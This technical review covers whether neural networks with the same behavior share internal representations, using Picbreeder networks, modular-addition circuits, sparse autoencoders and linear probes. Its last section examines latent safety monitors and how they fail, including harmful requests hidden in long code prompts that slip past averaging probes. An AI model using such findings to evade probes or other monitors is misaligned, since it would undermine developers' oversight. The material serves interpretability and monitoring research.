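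The first set of networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose their favorites from 15 pictures at a time. An evolutionary algorithm then produced the next generation by randomly altering the networks that had generated the favorites, sometimes adding units or connections. Visitors could continue from each other's pictures, and there was no fixed target. Kumar and colleagues studied the networks that generated a skull, a butterfly and an apple.

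They rewrote each evolved network as an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave this architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the picture, using all 65,536 pixels of a 256 × 256 image for 100,000 steps. The trained networks' pictures look the same as the originals. This is near-equality on a dataset, but the pixels are so dense that it comes close to near-equality everywhere in the frame.

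The two skull networks look very different inside. In the evolved one, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 units have a distinct picture, and the rest pass copies from layer to layer. In the trained network, symmetry appears only at the output, and the 12 layers before it contain irregular patches of fine detail.

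Kumar and colleagues also changed one weight at a time and redrew the picture. In the evolved networks, changing one weight opens the skull's mouth, changing another makes it wink, and changing a third swings the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained networks, changing a weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. The contrast persisted when the researchers shifted groups of weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Training networks with only ReLU units also produced disorder.

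They attribute the difference to the order of learning. Symmetry entered the skull's ancestry between steps 20 and 36, long before the picture looked like a skull, and later features built on it. Gradient descent instead fitted the whole picture at once. They also cite a 2011 experiment in which the same kind of evolutionary algorithm had to reproduce Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, so the lack of a target may matter more than the algorithm.

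### Objections, and why large models remain a hypothesis

The skull experiment shows that gradient descent did not find an orderly solution that the network's architecture could express. But the two networks in each pair came from different procedures, so the experiment doesn't show how much ordinary training runs differ from one another.

The test with single weights also favors the evolved networks. Picbreeder's visitors chose among random variations, so a network whose variations looked interesting was likely to have more descendants. The training was also unusual because it used every pixel at every step. It therefore lacked the noise from random batches, which selects aligned representations in Ziyin and Chuang's linear networks.

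For language models, the evidence is indirect. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, a model from 2020, to add up pencils, pens and erasers, and it was right all three times. With the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, it was wrong all three times. This suggests a fracture like the one in their example of bricks and apples. GPT-4 got both right, but that doesn't show that it counts with a single mechanism. There is also no known orderly language model to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might unify a fractured representation and that other architectures might behave differently, so they only hypothesize that their findings extend to large models.

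Later experiments show that gradient descent can reach more orderly solutions under some conditions. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) scored networks that generate pictures by the share of weights that can be changed while a vision-language model still recognizes the object. The measure is rough because it also counts weights that have no visible effect. Networks pruned with three standard methods scored zero. Removing units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, and retraining after each round, gave scores of at least 0.05 for all three pictures. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343, and its units became visibly more symmetric. The score peaked at a particular depth for each picture and fell quickly with more or fewer layers.

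In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained one network to draw a butterfly and a second to compress and reconstruct the first network's hidden activations. They also trained the first network to make those activations easy to compress. The first network's output was nearly identical to that of an ordinarily trained network, but its units followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

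They also tried this on a transformer that learns division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, a typical run fitted the training examples in under 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 to solve new ones. The added pressure cut the median time to solve new examples by a factor of about 12. During the delay, the network already answers the training examples correctly, so identical answers on the training set cannot distinguish a network that has memorized them from one that has learned to divide.

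Differences in organization can also affect how much a network forgets during further training. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) use the example of the absolute value function, whose graph is equally steep on both sides of zero. In a network they built by hand, one weight can control the steepness of both sides. They repeatedly fine-tuned networks to a different steepness and back, using only positive inputs, and then tested them on negative inputs. Because both sides can change together in the hand-built network, restoring the positive side also restores the negative side. Networks trained from scratch forgot substantially more than the hand-built one. Picture networks showed a similar pattern, although the advantage can disappear if the new target is too far from the old one.

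Two networks can therefore pass the same behavioral tests and then diverge after identical fine-tuning. Lehman and Stanley also coauthored the papers by Kumar and colleagues and by Sheppard and colleagues, so much of this follow-up comes from the group that proposed the hypothesis.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Networks trained on modular addition allow a closer comparison because gradient descent produced both networks being compared. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 59, where sums wrap around at 59 as hours do at 12. They concluded that some networks used the Clock, an algorithm earlier researchers had found, and others used one they named the Pizza.

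For addition on a 12-hour clock, both algorithms start by placing each number n on a circle at an angle of 30n degrees. To compute 10 + 3 = 1, they place 10 at 300°, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 at 90°, with coordinates (0, 1).

The Clock adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(300° + 90°) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(300° + 90°) = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, which is the position of 1.

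The Pizza takes the midpoint of the two points, (0.25, 0.07), which is at 15°. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its midpoint on the same line through the center, which lies at 15° on one side and 195° on the other. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1. A ReLU layer can approximate the doubling with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.

Both algorithms then score each possible answer c by its inner product with the result. With angles in degrees, the scores are

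Clock: cos(30(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(15(a − b))| × cos(30(a + b − c)).

For 10 + 3, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 and the nearest wrong answers 0.87. The Pizza multiplies these scores by an extra factor, here 0.26, which lowers them to 0.26 and 0.22. For 0 + 6, the factor is zero because the two points are opposite each other and their midpoint is the center of the circle. With 59 numbers, no two are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs are still hard to classify. The networks compensate by using several circles on which the numbers are spaced differently. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% with three circles and 100% for the full network.

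The architecture largely determined which algorithm appeared. The Clock needs multiplication, which attention can provide, while the Pizza needs only absolute values. Zhong and colleagues varied a setting that blends ordinary attention with constant attention, in which every token gets the same weight. Networks switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks needed a larger share to switch. About two thirds of the successful one-layer networks didn't place the numbers on circles.

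All the networks in this comparison reached 100% accuracy on sums they had not trained on. If they also fitted the training sums perfectly, they had the same top label on all 59² = 3,481 possible inputs. Their output scores still differed, because the Pizza networks' scores depend on the distance between the two numbers. The CIFAR-10 pair whose clusters were in different places also had equal accuracy but different outputs.

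### Is it really two algorithms?

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the two kinds of network are nearly the same. They build on the finding that a first-layer unit, before its nonlinearity, approximately computes

cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ),

where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, and φ and ψ are constants that the unit learns. If φ = ψ in every unit, a group of units that share a circle depends only on the sum of the two points, which is twice the Pizza's midpoint. If φ and ψ vary independently, the group preserves both points separately. Neither case produces the Clock's sum of angles.

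In hundreds of trained networks, the two constants mostly matched, with or without ordinary attention. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also downloaded one Pizza network and one Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues. In both, two directions explained more than 99% of the variation within a group of units, as the midpoint account predicts. Statistical tests still detected a small difference between the two architectures.

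The exception was a network that received the two numbers side by side instead of adding their vectors or passing them through attention. It used four directions about equally, so it preserved both points. It therefore differed from the others in the information it held, not only in its coordinates. The midpoint is the same for 10 + 3 and 3 + 10, so if the constants match exactly, even a refitted reader can't recover the order of the numbers from units that encode only the midpoint. A refitted reader could recover the order from the side-by-side network, although both kinds of network give the same answers.

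*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes Clock and Pizza networks at a higher level, at which both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and combining groups with different spacings leaves only one. For example, one group in a Pizza network had peaks about 3.9 numbers apart, so it could barely distinguish answers that differ by 4.

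Whether these networks use the same algorithm therefore depends on the level of detail. Zhong and colleagues measured real differences in the output scores, but these look more like variation within a family than two unrelated solutions. A modest form of the convergence view is therefore still tenable. However, networks that share an abstract algorithm can still use different circles, so a probe fitted to one spacing would give wrong results on another.

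### Many explanations of one network

If researchers can disagree about which algorithm a trained network uses, part of the freedom may lie in how they explain it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough for them to enumerate the candidate explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1. The network's weights and activations stay fixed throughout, and it gives the correct output for all four possible inputs.

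The experiments tested two common strategies for explaining a network. The first looks for a circuit, a part of the network that gives the same answers by itself, and then assigns a logical role to each unit in it. Many different circuits reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and a given circuit allowed several consistent assignments of roles. Multiple perfect circuits can arise when some connections are too weak to change any answer. If ten such connections can be kept or removed in any combination, they alone give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 perfect circuits.

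The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for units that match its intermediate steps. XOR, for example, can be computed as "either bit, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". To test a match, the experimenter changes an intermediate value in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change to the activations, and checks that the outputs still agree. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on the XOR network, and both passed perfectly, each at several places in the network.

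XOR has only four inputs, so an explanation can fit by coincidence more easily than usual, and a richer task might rule out more explanations. But the result means that two researchers who find different circuits haven't necessarily found different representations. Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique, or whether it is enough that it predicts the network's behavior and lets people control it.

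### What narrows the spread between recurrent networks

Studies of recurrent networks come closest to measuring how much ordinary training runs differ internally, because they repeat the same training from many random starting points. In *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, the solutions of networks trained with identical settings fell into a handful of types. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) also found several internal structures for one task, but most runs shared a largely independent group of units that produces the slow theta rhythm.

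Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained 3,400 networks on four tasks, with 50 random starting points for each condition. The tasks were remembering the latest signal on each input channel, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They call the spread between solutions "degeneracy" and measured it in three ways:

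- For dynamics, they fitted a linear rule that predicts each network's next internal state from earlier ones, and compared the rules up to rotation and reflection.
- For weights, they measured the distance between two networks' recurrent weights after the best reordering of units.
- For behavior, they measured how much the error varied between networks on longer trials than those in training.

| Change in training | Spread in dynamics | Spread in weights | Spread in behavior |
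|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| More units | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favoring sparse or low-rank weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding channels, lengthening the delay or requiring a second output. The networks' dynamics then varied less from one network to another, which supports the contravariance principle, that hard goals have fewer solutions. Their weights varied more, so the distance between two networks' weights is a poor guide to how differently they compute.

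Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's hidden activations instead of relying on its initial random features. Wider networks usually reshape their activations less, which can increase the spread across trained networks. Huang and colleagues therefore held the strength of feature learning constant when they varied width. Without this control, extra units may not narrow the spread.

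These results don't transfer directly to tools that read a network's activations. Huang and colleagues also compared activations using SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first drops the least variable directions. The four factors did not constrain the activations in the same way as they constrained the dynamics. Two networks can have similar dynamics while their activations at any moment remain hard to match.

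The recurrent networks were also matched only on training error, and networks with the same training error can still give different outputs on the training data. Their errors differed on longer trials, so some of the measured spread comes from networks that compute different functions. None of these studies compares many ordinary training runs whose outputs are exactly equal everywhere. The skull pairs come closest to equal outputs, but the two networks in each pair were produced by different procedures. The recurrent networks came from many runs of one procedure, but their behavior matched only loosely.

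Penalties narrow the set of solutions that produce the same behavior, but different penalties can favor different solutions. *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* illustrates this with a solvable model of recalling a stimulus.

In that 2026 paper, penalizing large weights leads to a minimal solution in which the stimulus, input weights, recurrent weights and output weights all align with a single direction. Penalizing large activations leads to a solution that spreads the stimulus over many directions and briefly amplifies it. Two networks trained with different penalties could therefore recall the stimulus equally well, but a probe fitted to the single direction in one could fail on the other.

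## What probes and sparse autoencoders can recover

A probe that fails on a second network may work once it is refitted to that network. The second network may instead represent the property in a form that no linear probe can use, or not represent it at all.

### What each reader assumes

A linear probe computes

w·h + b,

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of learned weights and b is a learned constant. It reports the property as present if the result is positive. The probe therefore assumes that a flat boundary separates activations with the property from activations without it. It doesn't assume that the property accounts for much of the variation in h.

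An SAE consists of an encoder and a decoder. In Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, the two parts are

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc) and ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation vector into a code f, a longer list of numbers that are zero or positive, and mostly zero. The decoder rebuilds the activation vector from the code. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of f is that feature's strength. Training minimizes

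‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + … + f_m),

where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalizes large codes, and λ sets the balance. Shrinking the codes and lengthening the decoder's columns would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so developers fix each column's length at 1. TopK SAEs have no penalty. They keep the k largest entries of each code and set the rest to zero.

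An SAE assumes more than a probe does, namely that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few directions from a fixed list. It is also trained without labels, so the loss alone determines which features it learns.

### Refitting after a linear change

Suppose every activation vector changes from h to Ah, where A is an invertible matrix. A fixed probe now computes

w·(Ah) + b = (Aᵀw)·h + b,

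which is what a different probe, with weights Aᵀw, would have computed on the original network. Its scores stay the same for every possible h only if Aᵀw = w. With 768 activations, this puts 768 conditions on the 589,824 entries of A. Many changes therefore leave any given probe intact, but a change made without regard to the probe will almost certainly alter its scores.

A refitted probe can use the weights A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of A:

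(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) + b = wᵀA⁻¹Ah + b = w·h + b.

Every score is the same as before, so the refitted probe makes the same correct decisions and the same mistakes.

This proves that a perfect replacement exists, but training may not find it. If A shrinks the direction that the probe uses by a factor of 100, the new weights along that direction must be 100 times as large. If training penalizes squared weights, the penalty on them will be 10,000 times as large, and training may produce a worse probe.

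For an SAE, we can replace W_enc with W_enc A⁻¹, and multiply W_dec and b_dec by A. The codes stay the same and the reconstruction becomes Aĥ. If the original reconstruction was perfect, so is the new one, with the same number of active features. But this SAE may no longer have the lowest loss. The reconstruction error is now ‖A(h − ĥ)‖², which gives more weight to directions that A stretches. The new decoder columns also need rescaling to length 1, which changes the size of the codes.

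| Change to the activations | Refitted linear probe | Refitted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same scores | Same codes, same loss |
| Multiplication by a positive number s | Same scores | Same features, if λ is also multiplied by s; TopK needs no adjustment |
| Any other invertible linear map | Same scores | Same features possible, but others may have a lower loss |

Rotating the residual stream of a model with RMSNorm therefore does not make a refitted SAE any worse, but stretching it can change the features. Suppose a TopK SAE with k = 1 has one feature along each of two axes, and the activations are (1, 2). The SAE keeps the second feature. Stretching the first coordinate tenfold changes the activations to (10, 2), so the SAE keeps the first feature instead.

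In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) measured how one such map, whitening, affects SAEs for two language models. Whitening rotates the activations onto uncorrelated axes and gives each axis equal variance. They applied the sparsity penalty to the whitened activations but undid the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error. With the standard penalty, whitening raised the accuracy of probes that read a single SAE feature from 75.7% to 81.2%, but lowered the share of variance that the SAEs explained from 81.3% to 77.2%. A linear probe on all the activations could give the same answers with or without whitening.

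### A recoding that defeats refitting

Refitting a linear probe can't undo every nonlinear change. Suppose a layer in one network has two binary activations, p and q. A linear probe for p only has to read the first. In a second network, the layer has activations r and q, where r is the exclusive-or (XOR) of p and q. No information is lost, because p is the XOR of r and q, but a linear probe can't compute XOR, so it can't recover p.

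But, as in the earlier four-input example, no linear probe can recover p from r and q. It would have to give (1, 0) and (0, 1) positive scores, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) scores of zero or less. The first two scores add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the last two, so the same sum would have to be both positive and not positive. The best linear probe gets three of the four cases right.

The second network's later layers need only one ReLU unit to recover p:

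p = r + q − 2ReLU(r + q − 1).

The two networks can therefore have the same output on every input, even though a linear probe recovers p from only one of them. A probe with a hidden ReLU unit would recover it from both.

An SAE can sometimes perform the nonlinear step that a linear probe cannot. Suppose an SAE on the second network has features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). It can reconstruct all four cases with at most one active feature each. This lowers the penalty, because the code for (1, 1) has size √2 instead of 2. A linear probe on the codes can recover p by adding the activations of the first two features.

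In the extreme case, a system could compute on data that stay encrypted at every step. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, point to homomorphic encryption, which allows arbitrary computation of this kind. Every intermediate state then contains the information the computation needs, in a format designed to be unreadable. They add that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many uses, which may hint at why trained networks have simpler formats.

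### What fixed behavior guarantees

If a network's output is g(h(x)), where h(x) is a layer's activations and g is the later layers, two inputs with the same activations must have the same output. The layer must therefore distinguish any two inputs that lead to different outputs. A probe at least as powerful as g can recover from the activations anything that can be worked out from the output. This is true of every network with the same behavior, however its representation is arranged.

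The guarantee covers the output but not the values used to compute it. If the output is the exclusive-or of two bits, a late layer may hold only the answer, and then no probe can recover either bit. A property that doesn't affect the output may be missing altogether. The guarantee also doesn't extend to weaker probes, except at the last hidden layer, where a linear probe can recover the logits.

In a transformer, the guarantee applies to the activations of all tokens together. Information that the output depends on may be stored at an earlier token until an attention layer moves it, so a probe that reads only the last token's activations in a middle layer could miss it.

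Each layer is a function of the one before, so information about the input can be lost with depth but not regained. Early layers therefore contain at least as much of it as late ones, even if a linear probe does better on the late ones. Almudévar and Ortega use this loss to explain why stitching can work in one direction and fail in the other. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues implies that standard transformers keep even irrelevant details of the prompt, though perhaps only as differences too small to use in practice.

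### A successful probe may show little about the network

A linear probe can also succeed when the network has learned nothing about the property. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) draws on a theorem that a linear readout of enough random nonlinear units can approximate almost any smooth function of the input. A probe may therefore recover a property simply because the layer is wide.

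They tested this on networks whose inputs were nonlinear functions of two hidden numbers. A linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly from an untrained network once it had about 100 units. They then measured how much of the variance in the activations the two numbers could explain. At a width of 1,024, the numbers explained about 20% of the variance in untrained networks, 78% in networks trained to report the numbers, and 99% in networks trained with weight decay as well. Probes worked almost perfectly on all three. In six pretrained vision models, the properties of simple scenes explained more of the variance than in a random network, but far less than they would if those properties dominated the representation.

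A probe may work as a safety monitor even if the network doesn't use the property it detects. But if the property is readable only because the layer happens to encode a lot of information about the input, it could become unreadable without any change in the network's behavior.

### Simple properties take up more room

Networks also represent some of the properties they compute much more strongly than others. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks to output an easy and a hard property of a list of 32 bits, namely the value of a single bit and whether the sum of four other bits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, and both had the same role in the output. Yet the easy property explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, and the hard one only about 5%.

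Part of the gap comes from the order of learning. When the researchers trained the hard property first, the gap narrowed but did not close. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear property in more than one way. For example, the two ways to compute XOR described earlier give different intermediate activations, and no linear map connects them. Rare properties also accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

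The bias has exceptions. Residual image networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, represented shape more strongly than color when classifying single objects, although color was easier to learn. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off units, slightly favored the hard property under some optimizers.

Behavior doesn't require these proportions. An invertible linear change to the last hidden layer could give the hard property most of the variance and leave the outputs the same. The bias comes from training. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it may also explain some of the similarity between networks, because the same easy properties dominate all of them. In their comparisons, networks trained only on hard properties sometimes resembled networks trained on easy ones more than they resembled others trained on the same hard properties.

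An unregularized linear probe can find the hard property even when it accounts for little of the variance. SAEs are more likely to miss it, because they are trained to minimize squared reconstruction error, which favors capturing the directions with the most variance. An SAE could omit a property that accounts for 5% of the variance and still explain the other 95%. Lampinen and colleagues showed a similar loss when they kept only the highest-variance directions of one network. Two directions were enough to recover the easy property perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until they kept four.

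### Different seeds, different features

If an SAE recovered the features a network uses, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained TopK SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They found the best pairing of features between two SAEs, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights, and counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Two SAEs with 131,000 features each on Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of them, and two with 32,000 features each on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%.

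Some of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written description predicted its activity well. Even among nine SAEs, about 35% of features appeared in only one. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features "truly used" by the model.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) replied in *Position* that SAEs can be much more consistent. With settings chosen for consistency, the average cosine between matched features of TopK SAEs on Pythia 160M was 0.80, ranging from 0.51 for the rarest features to 0.96 for the most common. An average this high can still include many poor matches, so this result contradicts the earlier one less sharply than it may seem to. For example, the average would be 0.80 if 70% of features had a cosine of 0.95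 and the rest had 0.45.

Song and colleagues also cite a uniqueness theorem. Suppose two SAEs reconstruct the same data perfectly with at most k active features per input, and within each SAE, no two codes that sparse give the same reconstruction. If the data are varied enough, the two SAEs must have the same features up to order and scale. An invertible linear change to the data preserves these conditions, so in this ideal case a refitted SAE would recover the original features in their new directions.

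Real SAEs are far from this case because they leave part of the variance unexplained. The theorem also relies on a very large set of examples, k × C(m, k)² for m features, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of them. For 16 features and k = 3, that is 940,800 examples.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other SAEs had a close match for it, and unstable if at most 5% did. They also compared other types of SAE, all with 16,384 features.

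| Type of SAE | Average active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU (learned thresholds) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most stable SAE explained the least variance. Paulo and Belrose also found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, but Song and colleagues found the reverse. Their ReLU SAEs had a larger share of rarely active features, which matched poorly.

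Training for longer did not eliminate the unstable features, which leveled off at about 8%. Removing them damaged the reconstruction much less than removing stable ones, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features. Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they covered nearly the same part of the activation space each time.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Language models represent some concepts as curves or surfaces instead of single directions. For example, the days of the week lie around a circle. A sparse code can describe any point on a circle with three directions, at 0°, 120° and 240°, using at most two at a time. Directions at 60°, 180° and 300° work just as well. The cosine between a direction in one set and its nearest neighbor in the other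 is 0.5, so researchers would count no directions as shared. But both sets describe the same circle, and a linear probe could recover the same information from either code.

Some of the variation is predictable. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs per setting on Pythia 70M. With 64 active features per input, 64% of features had a match in both other runs. The share was 56% with 128 active features and only 3% with 256, where most features had almost stopped activating. At the 64-feature setting, six measurements from a single run were enough to rank a stable feature above an unstable one 87% of the time. Features with many close neighbors recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what Lim and colleagues had expected.

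### Larger SAEs split and combine features

The features also depend on the size of the SAE. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features on one layer of GPT-2. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 had no close match in the smallest. Adding such features to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, so they captured information it had missed.

Other features in larger SAEs were finer versions of those in smaller ones. Leask and colleagues discuss an earlier study in which a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded text. Features can also combine. A small SAE might have three features for colors and three for shapes, and need two of them to describe a blue square. A larger SAE could have a feature for each of the nine combinations, and need only one. The sparsity penalty favors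 these combined features, as it does the (1, 1) feature in the exclusive-or example.

To test for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. The second SAE had 2,304 directions and explained 55% of the variance in the first SAE's decoder directions, using about four of its own for each. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people and Germany, among others. They conclude that no single SAE size gives a complete list of indivisible features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

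## What monitors lose when activations shift

Developers fit a latent monitor to one model and one collection of text, then rely on it as users send new kinds of input and the model is updated. Either change can shift the activations that the monitor reads. Any resulting drop in the monitor's performance matters to developers in practice and roughly indicates how far the representations have moved.

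### Three kinds of latent monitor

Probes are the most common kind of monitor. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was deploying probes on the internal activity of its Claude models to flag potential misuse while they generate a response. Google has put probes into its Gemini models for the same purpose.

A monitor can also track an SAE feature and raise an alarm when it is unusually active. Anthropic has used such features for investigation, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists them among the practical tools of its alignment assessment.

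An anomaly detector needs no examples of harm. It learns what a layer's activations look like on ordinary inputs, for instance their average and spread, and flags any new activation vector that is too far from them. It may catch a kind of harm that nobody anticipated, but it also flags harmless but unusual inputs.

Developers want latent monitors mainly because they take little computation. A linear probe that reads 4,096 activations in each of 46 layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the roughly 8 billion that a small separate language model needs.

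### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

Recall is the share of harmful cases a monitor catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. Lowering the alarm threshold raises both, so a recall figure means little without the false-alarm rate. Many papers instead report the AUC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one. A perfect monitor has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5.

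McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on one layer of Llama-3.3-70B to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as medical advice. The training conversations were synthetic. On other datasets, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best text-based monitor caught 55%, but the probes used about a millionth as much computation as the language models they were compared with.

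A false-alarm rate of 1% is high when the target cases are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are high-stakes. The probe would catch 43 of them and also flag 999 others, so about 96% of its alarms would be false.

McKenzie and colleagues propose a cascade in which a probe checks every conversation and passes those with the least certain scores to a language model. For a given amount of computation, the combination did better than either monitor alone. The probes also improved considerably with as few as 32 labeled examples from the kind of data they would be used on.

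Anthropic's system is a cascade too. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They set its threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary conversations. It missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a stored collection of jailbreaks, and probes that read fewer layers did worse.

In the production version, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a classifier built from a smaller Claude model, and the system combines the two scores. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the combined system and found one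 serious vulnerability, but this doesn't show how the probe would have done by itself.

### Losses when the input changes

Longer prompts alone make some probes fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations, then hid harmful requests among large amounts of computer code.

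| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% |
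| Linear probe, highest moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 5.4% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% |

Averaging explains the worst result. Suppose each of 100 harmful tokens scores 5 and every other token scores −1. A prompt with only the harmful tokens averages 5. In a 900,000-token prompt containing the same harmful tokens, the average is about −0.999 and the monitor raises no alarm, even though the highest ten-token window still scores 5.

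Taking the highest score also has a drawback, because a longer prompt gives more chances for a false alarm. If each harmless token had a one-in-a-million chance of setting off the alarm, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set it off 59% of the time. The linear probe in the fifth row of the table has this problem.

These losses are weak evidence about representations. The attention probe that used ten-token windows caught 97% of the long attacks without training on any long prompts. The activations on the harmful tokens must still have carried the signal, and the other probes lost it when they combined the tokens. Training on long prompts also solved the problem but cost 22 times as much.

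### Probes after fine-tuning

Testing a probe on a retrained model shows more directly how far representations move from one network to another. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to detect harmful requests from the activations of four base models, which had not yet been trained as chatbots. Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model, a chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1.

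The test prompts came from XSTest, which pairs harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, with harmful ones that share the same alarming words. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe prompt turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. Directions unrelated to safety, such as the one for whether a prompt starts with "How", turned by similar amounts in the reasoning models.

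A probe with weights w responds only to movement along w, so part of a rotation can leave its output unchanged. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two round clouds of equal size, the old probe would keep cos 30°, or 87%, of the separation available in the new model after a 30° rotation. In the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98%, and in all four cases this was more than the measured angles predicted.

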